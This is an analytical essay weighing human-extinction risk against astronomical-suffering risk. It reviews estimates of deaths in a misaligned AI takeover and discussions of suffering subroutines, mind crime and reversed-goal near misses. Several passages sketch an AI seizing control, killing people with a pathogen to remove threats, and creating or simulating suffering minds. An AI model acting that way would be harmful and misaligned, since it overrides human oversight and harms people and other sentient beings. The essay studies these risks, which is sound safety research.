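Many measures would prevent more than one kind of extinction. Suppose a measure moves one point of extinction risk into human control, drawing on the two extinction states in proportion to their weights, so that three quarters of the point comes from AI without humans. Preventing those extinctions lowers suffering risk by 0.0225 points, and preventing the rest raises it by 0.0125, for a net fall of 0.01. The net effect would be zero if 62.5% of the prevented extinctions would have left an AI behind. With these rates, a programme aimed mostly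 at pandemics would raise suffering risk slightly, and one aimed mostly at misaligned AI would lower it.

The suffering rate for "no powerful agent left" may also be above zero, because another technological species might evolve. If the chance of that were 80%, and the new species had the same 6.2% risk of astronomical suffering as humanity in the example, the rate would be 0.80 × 0.062, or about 0.05. That is the same as the rate for human control, so preventing a pandemic from killing everyone would make almost no difference to the probability of astronomical suffering.

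A harder problem is that the 5% suffering rate may not apply to futures that move into human control. That rate describes futures in which humans keep control anyway. Futures that avoid extinction only because of one extra precaution may be much worse governed. If their suffering rate were 9%, moving one percentage point of probability from AI without humans to human control would add 0.01 percentage points of suffering risk instead of removing 0.03.

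Medical statisticians face a version of this problem when they ask how many people would die of one disease if nobody could die of anything else. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that the standard calculation answers that question only if the causes of death are independent after accounting for the patient characteristics in the model. The causes often aren't independent, and then the result isn't a meaningful probability. People who have so far escaped one disease may differ from those who would have died of it.

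Sienicki and Sienicki describe another way conditional rates can mislead, using recovery from catastrophes. If a measure prevents the more recoverable catastrophes, the remaining ones look worse on average even though the overall risk falls. Something similar happens in the example if a perfect vaccine programme moves all five percentage points of "no powerful agent left" into human control. The probability of suffering given extinction rises from 6% to 8%, although no future in which humans die out has become worse. The probability of both extinction and astronomical suffering stays at 1.2%. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing joint probabilities like this one. When an action changes both weights and rates, it is safest to calculate the whole sum before and after the action.

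### Whether many routes add up to a high risk

Each suffering rate so far has been a single number that covers several routes to astronomical suffering. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that people underestimate the total. He writes that any single route may look unlikely, as most specific predictions about the distant future do. But the routes are disjunctive, meaning any one of them would be enough, and he cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to underestimate the probability of disjunctive events.

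How large the effect is depends on how the routes relate to each other. Take five routes, each with an invented probability of 3% given that a powerful agent survives:

| How the routes relate | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 5 × 0.03 | 15% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.97⁵ | 14.1% |
| Always occur together | 0.03 | 3% |

The first two results are close because independent events this rare seldom coincide. Gloor thinks several kinds of astronomical suffering could quite possibly occur in the same future, so the routes are not strictly exclusive. That alone would barely affect his argument, but a strong tendency for the routes to occur together would weaken it.

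They do have things in common. Each requires a powerful agent, so the total can never exceed the chance that one persists. With the 95% from the earlier example, the independent case falls from 14.1% to 13.4%. Most of the routes probably also depend on whether minds running on computers can suffer. If all five routes need some shared condition with probability *c*, and are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is

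*c* × [1 − (1 − 0.03/*c*)⁵].

Each route keeps its average probability of 3% throughout, so a less likely condition means that each route is more likely when the condition holds:

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 14.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 3% | 100% | 3% |

A shared condition weakens Gloor's argument less than one might expect. If the condition has a 50% chance of being met, the total probability hardly falls, and even at 10% the total is nearly three times the probability of a single route. The number of routes becomes irrelevant only if the condition is very unlikely. For example, someone who gives digital minds a 5% chance of being able to suffer can't give the routes that require digital minds to suffer a combined probability above 5%, however many there are.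 Gloor himself mentions a credence of 5% or lower, and argues that it would still matter a great deal because so much suffering is at stake.

That reply is about the expected amount of suffering, which behaves differently from the probability of any suffering at all. An average of 0.15 routes occur per future in every row of both tables, so if each route added the same amount of suffering, the expected amount would also be the same in every row. With exclusive routes, 15 futures in 100 would each contain the suffering from one route, while with routes that always coincide, 3 in 100 would each contain five times as much. Someone who wants to minimize expected suffering therefore doesn't need to decide how much the routes overlap, but someone who quotes "the probability of an s-risk" does.

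The reverse holds for safeguards, because a disaster gets past them only if all of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. They then check seven real alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively conclude that the techniques have many of these in common.

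Overlap between routes to disaster thus lowers the chance of at least one disaster, but overlap between safeguards raises it. A single fault may well produce both kinds of overlap. If a powerful AI were indifferent to suffering and nobody noticed in time, several safeguards would fail at once, and suffering subroutines and mind crime would both become more likely. Multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure as though they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance of such a future.

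*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a forum post about extinction-level AI risk, objects to this way of arguing because any event can be written as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements, so the label proves little without good estimates for the items on the list. Its example begins with a single project to build human-level AI. For that project to cause doom directly, the AI must have goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its makers must fail to align it (25%), it must get access to real-world resources (75%), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each figure is conditional on the ones before it, and their product is 5.25%. The danger looks conjunctive for a single project because all four requirements must be met. But there will be many such projects over time, and the danger looks disjunctive when they are considered together, since any one of them could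 cause doom. The post puts this overall risk at about 25%.

The objection also applies to routes to suffering. Suppose someone splits "suffering subroutines" into robots that suffer and software subagents that suffer, and gives each of the six routes 3% because that feels right for an unlikely scenario. If the routes are independent, the total rises from 14.1% to 16.7%, even though nothing about the world has changed. Someone could also merge all the routes into one called "a powerful agent doesn't care about suffering" and give that 3%, which would make the total 3%.

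Gloor is right about a common mistake in combining risks. Someone who assigns 3% to each of five quite different routes and concludes that the total risk is about 3% has almost certainly combined them incorrectly. Whether 3% is reasonable for any one route depends on evidence about that route, not on how many routes there are.

### Exclusive events with a common cause

Even if extinction ruled out suffering, something that raised the risk of one would not necessarily lower the risk of the other. Two invented worlds show why. Both examples assume that extinction leaves no powerful agent, since this assumption most favors the opposite conclusion.

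| | Careful world | Careless world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 5% | 40% |
| Probability of suffering given survival | 2% | 20% |
| Probability of suffering overall | 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% | 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% |

Extinction and suffering are mutually exclusive in both worlds, yet the careless world has a higher risk of each. It has fewer surviving futures, 60 in 100 instead of 95, which alone would reduce the risk of suffering by more than a third. But the risk of suffering in each surviving future is ten times as high, which far outweighs that reduction. Mutual exclusivity means that no single future can contain both outcomes. Both can still be more likely in one world than in another, as long as their probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

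In medicine, for example, death from lung cancer and death from a heart attack exclude each other, but smoking raises the risk of both. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) describes a lifelong heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54, and asks how long he would have lived if he had not died of it. The question can't be answered without specifying how he would have avoided that death. If he had never smoked, his risks of heart disease, diabetes and other cancers would have been lower too, and he might have lived much longer. If chemotherapy had saved him, those other risks would have remained, and he might not have gained many years. Höfler concludes that researchers should evaluate the actions that remove an outcome, not the removal by itself.

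If people in the careless world reduce the risk of extinction from 40% to 5% with vaccines and shelters but remain as careless as before, the suffering risk rises from 12% to 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. If they achieve the same reduction by becoming careful, the suffering risk falls to 1.9%, a tenth of what it is in the first case.

Analysts who ignore a shared cause can therefore get the size of an effect wrong, or even its direction. *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* estimates the burden of breast cancer by removing it from the death statistics and holding all other causes of death fixed. It acknowledges that diet, smoking and body weight affect several diseases, and that if deaths from other causes also fell when breast cancer disappeared, the true impact would be larger than reported. But two risks with a shared cause don't always fall together. *Long-term survival of cancer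 patients compared to heart failure and stroke* names smoking as a risk factor for heart disease, stroke and various cancers, yet it cites an analysis of Spanish women in which deaths from heart disease and stroke were lower in 1994 than in 1981, with no significant effect on cancer deaths.

Learning that the risk of extinction is high can raise someone's probability of astronomical suffering, even though learning that extinction has happened would lower it. Suppose that someone thinks the careful and careless worlds are equally likely to be the real one. Their probability of astronomical suffering is then the average of 1.9% and 12%, or just under 7%. If they learn that the risk of extinction is 40%, they know that they live in the careless world and should raise that probability to 12%. If they learn that extinction has happened, they should lower it to zero.

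Extinction is also evidence of a higher probability of suffering if it leaves behind an AI as likely to cause suffering as the people it replaced. If the two worlds are still equally likely, but the suffering rates of 2% and 20% apply whether or not humans survive, then extinction and suffering are independent within each world. For someone who doesn't know which world they are in, however, the probability of suffering is 18% given extinction and about 9% given survival. Extinction is eight times as likely in the careless world, so it is strong evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't cause any of the additional suffering.

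The best real-world candidate for a common cause of this kind is probably a race between companies or countries to build advanced AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how such a race can raise several risks at once. A company in a hurry might spend too little on information security and let someone malicious steal its AI. Researchers might mistake progress in capabilities for progress in safety, which would leave less time to learn how to keep powerful systems under control. Military competition could put AI in charge of weapons and make any loss of control deadlier.

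Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss astronomical suffering as such, but extending their argument to it seems reasonable. Developers too rushed to check whether they can control an AI are unlikely to check whether its subagents can suffer. A race also creates rivals, and two of Sotala and Gloor's six routes, competitive dystopia and extortion, require rivals. This is a good reason to expect some positive relation between the two risk levels, but we can't tell from it how strong the relation is.

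Other causes could move the two risks in opposite directions. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI could make a global totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow. Such a regime might lower the risk of extinction by ending the race between countries and guarding its laboratories closely, but it might also leave nobody able to stop it from being cruel. In this third world, again with invented numbers, the risk of extinction is 2% and the chance of astronomical suffering if humans survive is 30%. Going from the careless world to this one would reduce the risk of extinction from 40% to 2% and raise the risk of astronomical suffering from 12% to 29%.

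## AI takeover: whether humans survive and whether minds suffer

If misaligned AI systems take over, humans will either survive under AI control or die out. Their chance of survival depends on whether the AI has any reason to leave them alive, but the amount of suffering that follows depends mostly on which minds the AI builds or simulates afterwards.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

Much of the recent debate starts from Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He guesses that if AI takes over, human extinction is about 25% likely, and on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

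He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if the AI turns them into someone quite different without their informed consent, or uploads them against their will (scans their brains and runs copies on a computer). Human minds of a sort could therefore still exist, and suffer, in some of the futures he counts as extinction. He notes that living people could also meet fates as bad as death or worse, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

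Industrial expansion is the biggest of the three causes of death that Greenblatt considers. An AI that covered the planet with factories and power plants might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for energy and raw material, killing people as a byproduct. He agrees that everyone would die if the AI had no reason at all to keep people alive. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* reaches the same conclusion about an AI truly indifferent to humans, citing all the energy in the biosphere. The disagreement is about AI systems that have some slight reason to spare people.

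Greenblatt thinks sparing humans would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With a delay that short, the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If it kept people only as uploads, the loss might be about one trillionth. Even if it spared humans, the AI might still destroy the biosphere and put the survivors in a shelter.

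He puts the chance of at least a small motive to spare people at 85%. The AI might care a little itself, or others might offer it something in return for keeping people alive. Those others could be aliens it meets later or partners in acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seems like a large loss. Several AIs might be racing, so that any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might never act on the motive, much as human organizations rarely act on tiny priorities, even when doing so would take little effort.

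That gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the product to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises it a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

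The other two causes are an AI's active wish to kill people and the takeover itself. An AI might develop goals about humans because humans feature so heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to matter much, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the condition of the people now alive. The number of people a takeover would kill is very uncertain, and he thinks it could be most people or almost none.

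| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The last row follows from the others. The three extinction figures add up to 24%. In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%.

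### Is slight concern enough?

The result depends heavily on the 85%. A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that the AI cares "even a little bit" at only 10% to 15%. The commenter assigns about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5% to 10% to aliens. Combining the 10% to 15% estimate with Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motive fails raises the chance that no sufficient motive exists from about a third to about nine tenths.

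The commenter's main reason is that an AI would have a lasting concern for humans only if alignment had gone very well, in which case there would be no takeover. If the AI did end up with some human-related goal, the commenter expects something like crude simulated humans who constantly praise the AI, so that future might contain many minds even though no humans had survived.

The meaning of "slight concern" is also in dispute. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares it to shopping. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still always find a better use for the matter they would take up.

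Another commenter estimates how much computing an AI could do instead with the matter needed to keep a person alive. If a kilogram of matter can perform 10^35 operations per second, and keeping one person in minimal comfort takes 100 times their body weight in matter, then the AI could perform about 10^39 more operations for each second it didn't support that person. All of today's computers together would need roughly three billion years to perform that many.

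Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources however rich it becomes. He thinks people often care in this way. He writes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that humans are a single example, and a species that evolved to live in groups. They are right that this is weak evidence about minds in general. It is better evidence about AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, but those systems could learn what people care about without caring about it themselves.

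In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they think AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny amount of care would be enough, but he says in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that getting an AI to care a tiny amount is "basically the same problem as 100% caring". He compares it to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system for the rest, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

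The comparison works if the goal is for AI to care about people in a way they would welcome. It works less well if the goal is only for humans to survive, because an AI could want some humans to exist without understanding or sharing most of their values.

The fuller argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same website, has a similar gap. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had about humans. It might edit people to suit its taste, as humans might remove parasites that cause agony from nature. It might grant people's spiteful and vengeful wishes along with their nobler ones. Or it might put everyone's uploads into a simulation, where the first to master the environment become permanent dictators.

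In most of these examples somebody survives, at least as an upload. The examples support the claim that few kinds of slight concern lead to a good future, but not the claim that everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares base the second claim on their expectation that the AI won't develop such concern at all, and they stress that the examples aren't predictions. If that expectation is wrong, some of the futures they describe would be worse for the people in them than a quick death.

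### Deaths during the takeover

An AI that cares slightly about people might still kill them to take over. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers this by far the most plausible way for everyone, or nearly everyone, to die. Missiles, sabotage or a rival AI could still threaten an AI only somewhat smarter than humanity. Once robots could keep its machines running, it could remove those threats by killing people with a pathogen.

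Greenblatt answers that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI slowly gathering power might provoke more resistance by killing people early. His critics reply that coup leaders need subjects to rule, and an AI doesn't. The critics' argument seems stronger, at least for an AI that already has robots to do its work. Until then, it needs human workers, which gives it a reason to avoid mass killing.

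An AI takeover might kill either a small share of people or nearly everyone. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Linch finds it implausible that about 35% of people would die, and considers both fewer than 5% and more than 95% more plausible, even in a very violent takeover. An AI strong enough to win without a fight would have little need to kill anyone, while one that had already killed billions might kill the survivors too, because they would have strong reason to resist.

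The average number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to the chance of extinction. If half of all takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, 50% of people would die on average, just as in Greenblatt's estimate, but the chance of extinction would be 50% instead of 25%.

MacAskill, commenting on the same post, thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, humans still have a better than even chance, maybe 80% or more, of surviving beyond 2100. He estimates that all of current civilization uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough for a few AIs to care a little about keeping humans alive. They might do so out of nostalgia, or to keep promises they made to win human allies. He also thinks that in most such scenarios people in general would be fairly content with the arrangement.

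His 80% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 75% chance of survival. Disempowerment includes voluntary handovers, which are presumably less deadly than seizures of power. His estimate also extends only to 2100, while Greenblatt's extends to 300 years after a takeover.

One reason MacAskill gives for an AI to keep humans alive is that it might want to run scientific experiments on them. That would count as survival in every estimate above, so a high chance of survival does not necessarily mean a low risk of suffering.

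### Survival as evidence of alignment

If misaligned AI usually kills everyone and aligned AI never does, then finding humans alive long after the arrival of superintelligence is evidence that the AI is aligned. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is aligned, and *v* the probability that humans survive if it isn't. Assuming that humans always survive under aligned AI, Bayes' rule gives the share of surviving futures in which the AI is misaligned:

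(1 − *a*)*v* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*v*].

With alignment at 30%, the answer varies a great deal with *v*:

| Chance of survival if the AI is misaligned | Share of surviving futures with misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 75% | 64% |

Someone who expects misaligned AI to kill nearly everyone can thus treat survival as very good news, but someone who expects it to spare people can't, because survival would then be common whether or not the AI was aligned.

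Greenblatt's figure is the chance that humans survive given a takeover, so it can't be used as the source for the 75% in the last row, which also covers misaligned AIs that try to take over and fail, or never try. Suppose that half of misaligned AIs take over, that humans survive 75% of those takeovers, and that they always survive otherwise. Out of 1,000 futures, 300 have aligned AI, 350 have misaligned AI that never takes over, and about 262 have humans living under AI after a takeover. The AI is misaligned in 67% of the futures where humans survive, but it has taken over in only 29% of them.

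The argument treats survival as evidence of alignment, so it doesn't imply that helping people survive makes AI more aligned. A measure that only made misaligned AI less deadly would raise *v* and leave *a* unchanged. Survival would then be more common but weaker evidence of alignment. Misaligned AI that spares people also may not be typical of misaligned AI. Some of it may be a near miss, with goals close enough to human ones to include keeping people around.

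### How suffering subroutines could arise

An AI can cause suffering without aiming to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. The AI expands into space because more matter and energy let it compute more digits. To expand, it needs factories, control centers, defenses and workers. According to the essay, the workers would more plausibly be AI systems designed for the job than enslaved humans, so killing everyone wouldn't leave the AI short of labor.

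Sotala and Gloor explain why such workers might feel pain. Something like pain guides behavior in a wide range of animals, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be regarded as capable of feeling it. Since evolution produced pain, Sotala and Gloor think it may be the simplest way to guide behavior, and an AI designing robots or software subagents might arrive at the same solution. Gloor also cites work linking suffering to powerful ways of learning.

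The workers might have little happiness to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory in which negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, through which an individual builds up skills, friendships and other resources. An AI running a command economy would have a use for fixed responses to problems, but perhaps not for workers who build up resources of their own. If the theory is right, its workers could feel fear and distress but hardly any joy.

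Nothing would then push the AI to spare its workers from suffering. Humans evolved empathy because they needed the cooperation of those they lived among, and an AI that controls everything has no such need. People might also have programmed the AI to care only about humans, in which case it could treat people well and ignore its workers.

The argument from evolution is the weakest part of this account, because evolution can only modify the animals it already has. An engineer starting from scratch might get the same learning from an error signal that nobody feels. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the same limit on evolution when it argues that AI designs could be far more intelligent than the brain. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving between better and worse kinds of well-being without ever suffering.

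But an indifferent AI would have no reason to look for such a design if a painful one already worked. Gloor writes in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that such an AI would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit to its objectives". He expects especially many sentient subagents if several AIs compete, because they would constantly have to model each other and react under time pressure, and sentience could plausibly develop under those conditions.

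Greenblatt's argument that an AI might spare humanity because doing so takes few resources applies only partly to these workers. Protecting humanity takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, which might be a billionth of what a civilization spread across galaxies has. If painless workers were even 1% less productive than suffering ones, using them would mean giving up 1% of everything, ten million times as much. An AI could therefore care enough to spare every human but not nearly enough to prevent its workers' suffering. If painless workers are just as productive and the AI loses only the time it takes to design them, slight concern might be enough to protect them too, provided that it extends to them.

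### How mind crime could arise

Suffering subroutines do the AI's work, whereas the minds that suffer in mind crime are its experimental subjects. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that creates such simulations, puts them in different situations to learn about psychology and sociology, and then destroys them.

An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, or on planets with different starting conditions. The results would help it estimate how common intelligent aliens are, what they are likely to value and whether they build AI systems. An AI that expects to meet rivals in space could use this information. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, such simulations could repeat millions of years of human or wild-animal suffering many times in parallel.

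The subjects suffer because an accurate simulation has to include what happened to the originals. Leaving out disease and predators, for example, would spoil an experiment on evolution. A coarser simulation might contain no sentient minds, but it might also give worse answers. Gloor thinks that an AI with compassionate goals would accept somewhat worse answers and run fewer or less detailed simulations. An indifferent AI would choose whatever level of detail gave it the most information for the computing power. That level might well be coarse, since simulating every nerve cell of every animal is an inefficient way to study evolution. An AI could also create minds to threaten somebody who cares about them, but that requires a second powerful agent.

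An AI planning a takeover has an urgent reason to predict how people will react, so mind crime in simulations of people could begin while everyone is still alive. That reason disappears once nobody is left to resist, but the reasons to study evolution and aliens remain. If an AI wanted to study human psychology for its own sake, the death of every human would leave simulation as its only way to do so.

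### Would arbitrary goals produce suffering?

Michael St Jules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks...*, raised the possibility that some AI takeovers would kill everyone and involve no astronomical suffering. The AI might have no interest in consciousness or use for it, and there might be nobody left who cared about suffering. Preventing such a takeover could then increase the risk of suffering.

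Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with part of this in the discussion that followed. He wrote that suffering minds are "a pretty specific thing" among all the ways to arrange matter, so an AI that optimized for something random, such as paperclips or an entirely white field of view, would almost certainly produce no suffering and no pleasure. He compared building AI to throwing darts at a board where the bullseye is very good, some other areas are very bad, and missing the board scores zero.

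He made one exception, for an AI that can itself feel pleasure or suffering. That exception could be large, because an AI spread over many star systems would probably run as many copies, and if one copy can suffer, they all can.

Byrnes also doubted that developers would build AI with random goals, because everyone who builds AI wants it to do roughly what they intend. But he warned that this depends on the kind of AI, and that some designs could plausibly end up with such goals despite reasonable efforts to avoid them. He noted a conflict of interest, since the thread was about the value of research like his own.

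Gloor had already given a reason to doubt the zero score in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). He agrees that an AI with random goals is unlikely to value sentient minds in themselves. But it may create them as a means to its goals, as workers or in simulations of the kinds described above. He expects futures controlled by AI without compassion to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering, because they would contain so much goal-directed activity.

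Byrnes's argument is about what the AI is trying to make, while Gloor's is about what it uses to make it. A universe of paperclips contains no suffering, but the workforce that makes them might suffer. That workforce might be temporary, since an AI maximizing paperclips would eventually turn its factories into paperclips too. Other goals would require a workforce indefinitely. An AI computing pi would never finish, and an AI guarding against aliens would keep its defenses and its researchers.

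Even if Byrnes is right that almost none of the matter would suffer, total suffering could still be astronomical. If one star can support 10^25 minds, as estimated, and sentient workers use only one billionth of that capacity, there would still be 10^16 of them around a single star, over a million times today's human population. Byrnes's conclusion therefore requires the workforce to contain practically no suffering. The rarity of suffering minds among all arrangements of matter can't establish that, because the AI doesn't choose workers at random but selects them for their ability to learn and pursue goals.

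This doesn't show that Gloor's expectation is correct, because all the workers might be unconscious. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay treats unconscious workers as the best hope when an AI with bad or random values settles space, since everyone would be dead but the machinery would feel nothing. Gloor (2016) likewise writes in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* that futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity might differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

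### What suffering requires

The disagreement between Byrnes and Gloor is hard to resolve without knowing which physical systems can suffer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes consciousness, the capacity for any subjective experience, from sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences. It also contrasts two views about what consciousness requires. According to substrate neutrality, the material doesn't matter, so a silicon computer could be conscious. According to biological essentialism, only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular structures in nerve cells.

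If biological essentialism is true, neither route works on ordinary computers. After an AI takeover, only surviving humans and animals, and any organisms the AI created, could then suffer. Human extinction would therefore protect against suffering after a takeover, especially if the animals died too. But this protection depends on a contested theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a hypothetical computer that exactly reproduces a person's brain and controls a lifelike robot body. The robot would plead that it was conscious as convincingly as the person would. The thought experiment makes it uncomfortable to deny that the robot is conscious, but it doesn't show that the robot is, because the robot would behave the same way whether or not it was conscious.

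Even if computers can be conscious, capable AI workers might not be. Yudkowsky and Soares write that artificial intelligence probably doesn't require artificial consciousness, in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page on their book's website. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, sentience appears to be linked to intelligence and learning. Sotala and Gloor leave the question open. They reason that the simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create huge numbers of them by accident. Suffering would be rarer if it required something special, such as a particular kind of self-model.

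Suffering subroutines require that computers can have experiences, that capable artificial workers do have them, and that those experiences include severe suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each condition a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The probability of all three is then 12.5%. Someone who agrees about the first and third but gives the second a 5% chance gets 1.25%. Two people can therefore agree about the AI's motives and still differ tenfold on this probability.

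Mind crime largely avoids the second and third steps. A faithful simulation of a suffering animal copies whatever in the animal's brain produces the suffering, whether or not an engineer would have put it there. The risk depends on whether a simulation can be conscious at all and whether the AI has a use for one that detailed. Yudkowsky and Soares's view of artificial intelligence is therefore much less reassuring about mind crime than about suffering subroutines.

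Fernandez and colleagues judged the AI systems of 2024 probably not conscious, but wrote that nobody has a reliable way to tell. In *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness*, Rodriguez (2026) and Long, a philosopher who studies the subject, were still discussing how to prepare for AI systems that might be conscious. If people can't tell whether the systems they build are conscious, they can hardly be confident about whether workers that a superintelligence might design would be.

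### Where the suffering would fall

Since neither suffering subroutines nor mind crime needs living humans, a takeover could lead to both even if it killed everyone. An invented example shows what this means for the dispute about deaths. Suppose that a takeover has a 35% chance, and that these two routes lead to astronomical suffering in 10% of takeovers, whether or not people survive:

| | If 25% of takeovers kill everyone | If 90% of takeovers kill everyone |
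|---|---|---|
| Humans alive under AI | 26.25% | 3.5% |
| AI without humans | 8.75% | 31.5% |
| Astronomical suffering by these routes after a takeover | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Both human extinction and such suffering | 0.9% | 3.2% |

The risk of suffering is the same whether Greenblatt or Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how deadly a takeover would be. If takeovers are very deadly, extinction and suffering are more likely to occur together, and most of this suffering occurs in futures where humans have died out.

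The risk from these routes therefore rises and falls with the risk of a takeover by AI that doesn't care about suffering. Preventing such a takeover lowers the risk of extinction. It also lowers the risk of suffering, unless the humans or AI systems in charge instead care just as little about it. A measure that only makes a takeover less deadly, such as a shelter against engineered pathogens, saves lives but doesn't change the AI's reasons to build or simulate minds.

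The assumption of equal rates may be somewhat wrong. An AI that spares people out of respect for the wishes of any intelligent being might extend that respect to its workers, which would make suffering less likely where humans survive, but an AI that cares only about humans would not. An AI that keeps people alive as experimental subjects would add their suffering to any suffering by its machines. The amount of suffering depends more on which of these motives is most common than on how many people survive. Greenblatt's 85% covers any motive that might keep people alive, including those that don't extend to other minds.

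## Partly successful alignment

An AI with goals unrelated to human ones might create minds only as workers or inside simulations. An AI with nearly human goals would have a further reason to create them, because people want the future to be full of living beings. If it misunderstood what makes a life good, it could create enormous numbers of beings with terrible lives. Such a near miss happens only if alignment mostly succeeds, so some of the work that makes an AI less likely to kill everyone might also make this kind of suffering possible.

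### A reversed goal and badly made minds

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives two examples of near misses. In one, an AI contains a function *V* that perfectly represents human values and scores every possible future, and people tell the AI to maximize *V*. Then a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign, and the AI maximizes −*V*. It looks for the future that people would score lowest and spreads it through every galaxy it can reach. The more accurately *V* represents human values, the closer the AI gets to the outcome people would consider worst.

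Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would correct errors caused by cosmic rays, and several teams could specify the goal independently to catch human mistakes. But small errors that reverse a message do happen. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a security warning about Podesta's email account was real. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The warning came from hackers, who got into the account, a harm that neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have caused.

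In Tomasik's other case, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds have severe mental illnesses. Tomasik considers this perhaps slightly more realistic. The suffering would be far less concentrated than under a reversed goal, because the AI isn't aiming at it, but a universe full of depression, anxiety and schizophrenia would still be terrifying.

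Getting an AI to care about more kinds of beings could make the outcome worse if its goal is reversed or if it makes minds badly. An AI taught that insects matter would torment insects too if its goal were reversed. Badly made minds could be more numerous if they were animal minds, which may take little computing power to simulate. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power for one simulated human might be enough for 28 cows. Anyone who gives a cow's suffering more than a twenty-eighth of the weight of a human's would then think a universe of badly made cows worse than one of badly made humans.

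The safest moral theory to give an AI depends on what kind of error is made. If an AI that counted only happiness and ignored suffering had its goal reversed by mistake, it would only try to eliminate happiness. With its goal intact, though, it would try to fill the universe with minds it considered happy, so a mistake about happiness would be very dangerous. An AI that aimed only to reduce suffering wouldn't create those minds, but reversing its goal would be catastrophic.

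### Why something rare and bad has more room to grow than to shrink

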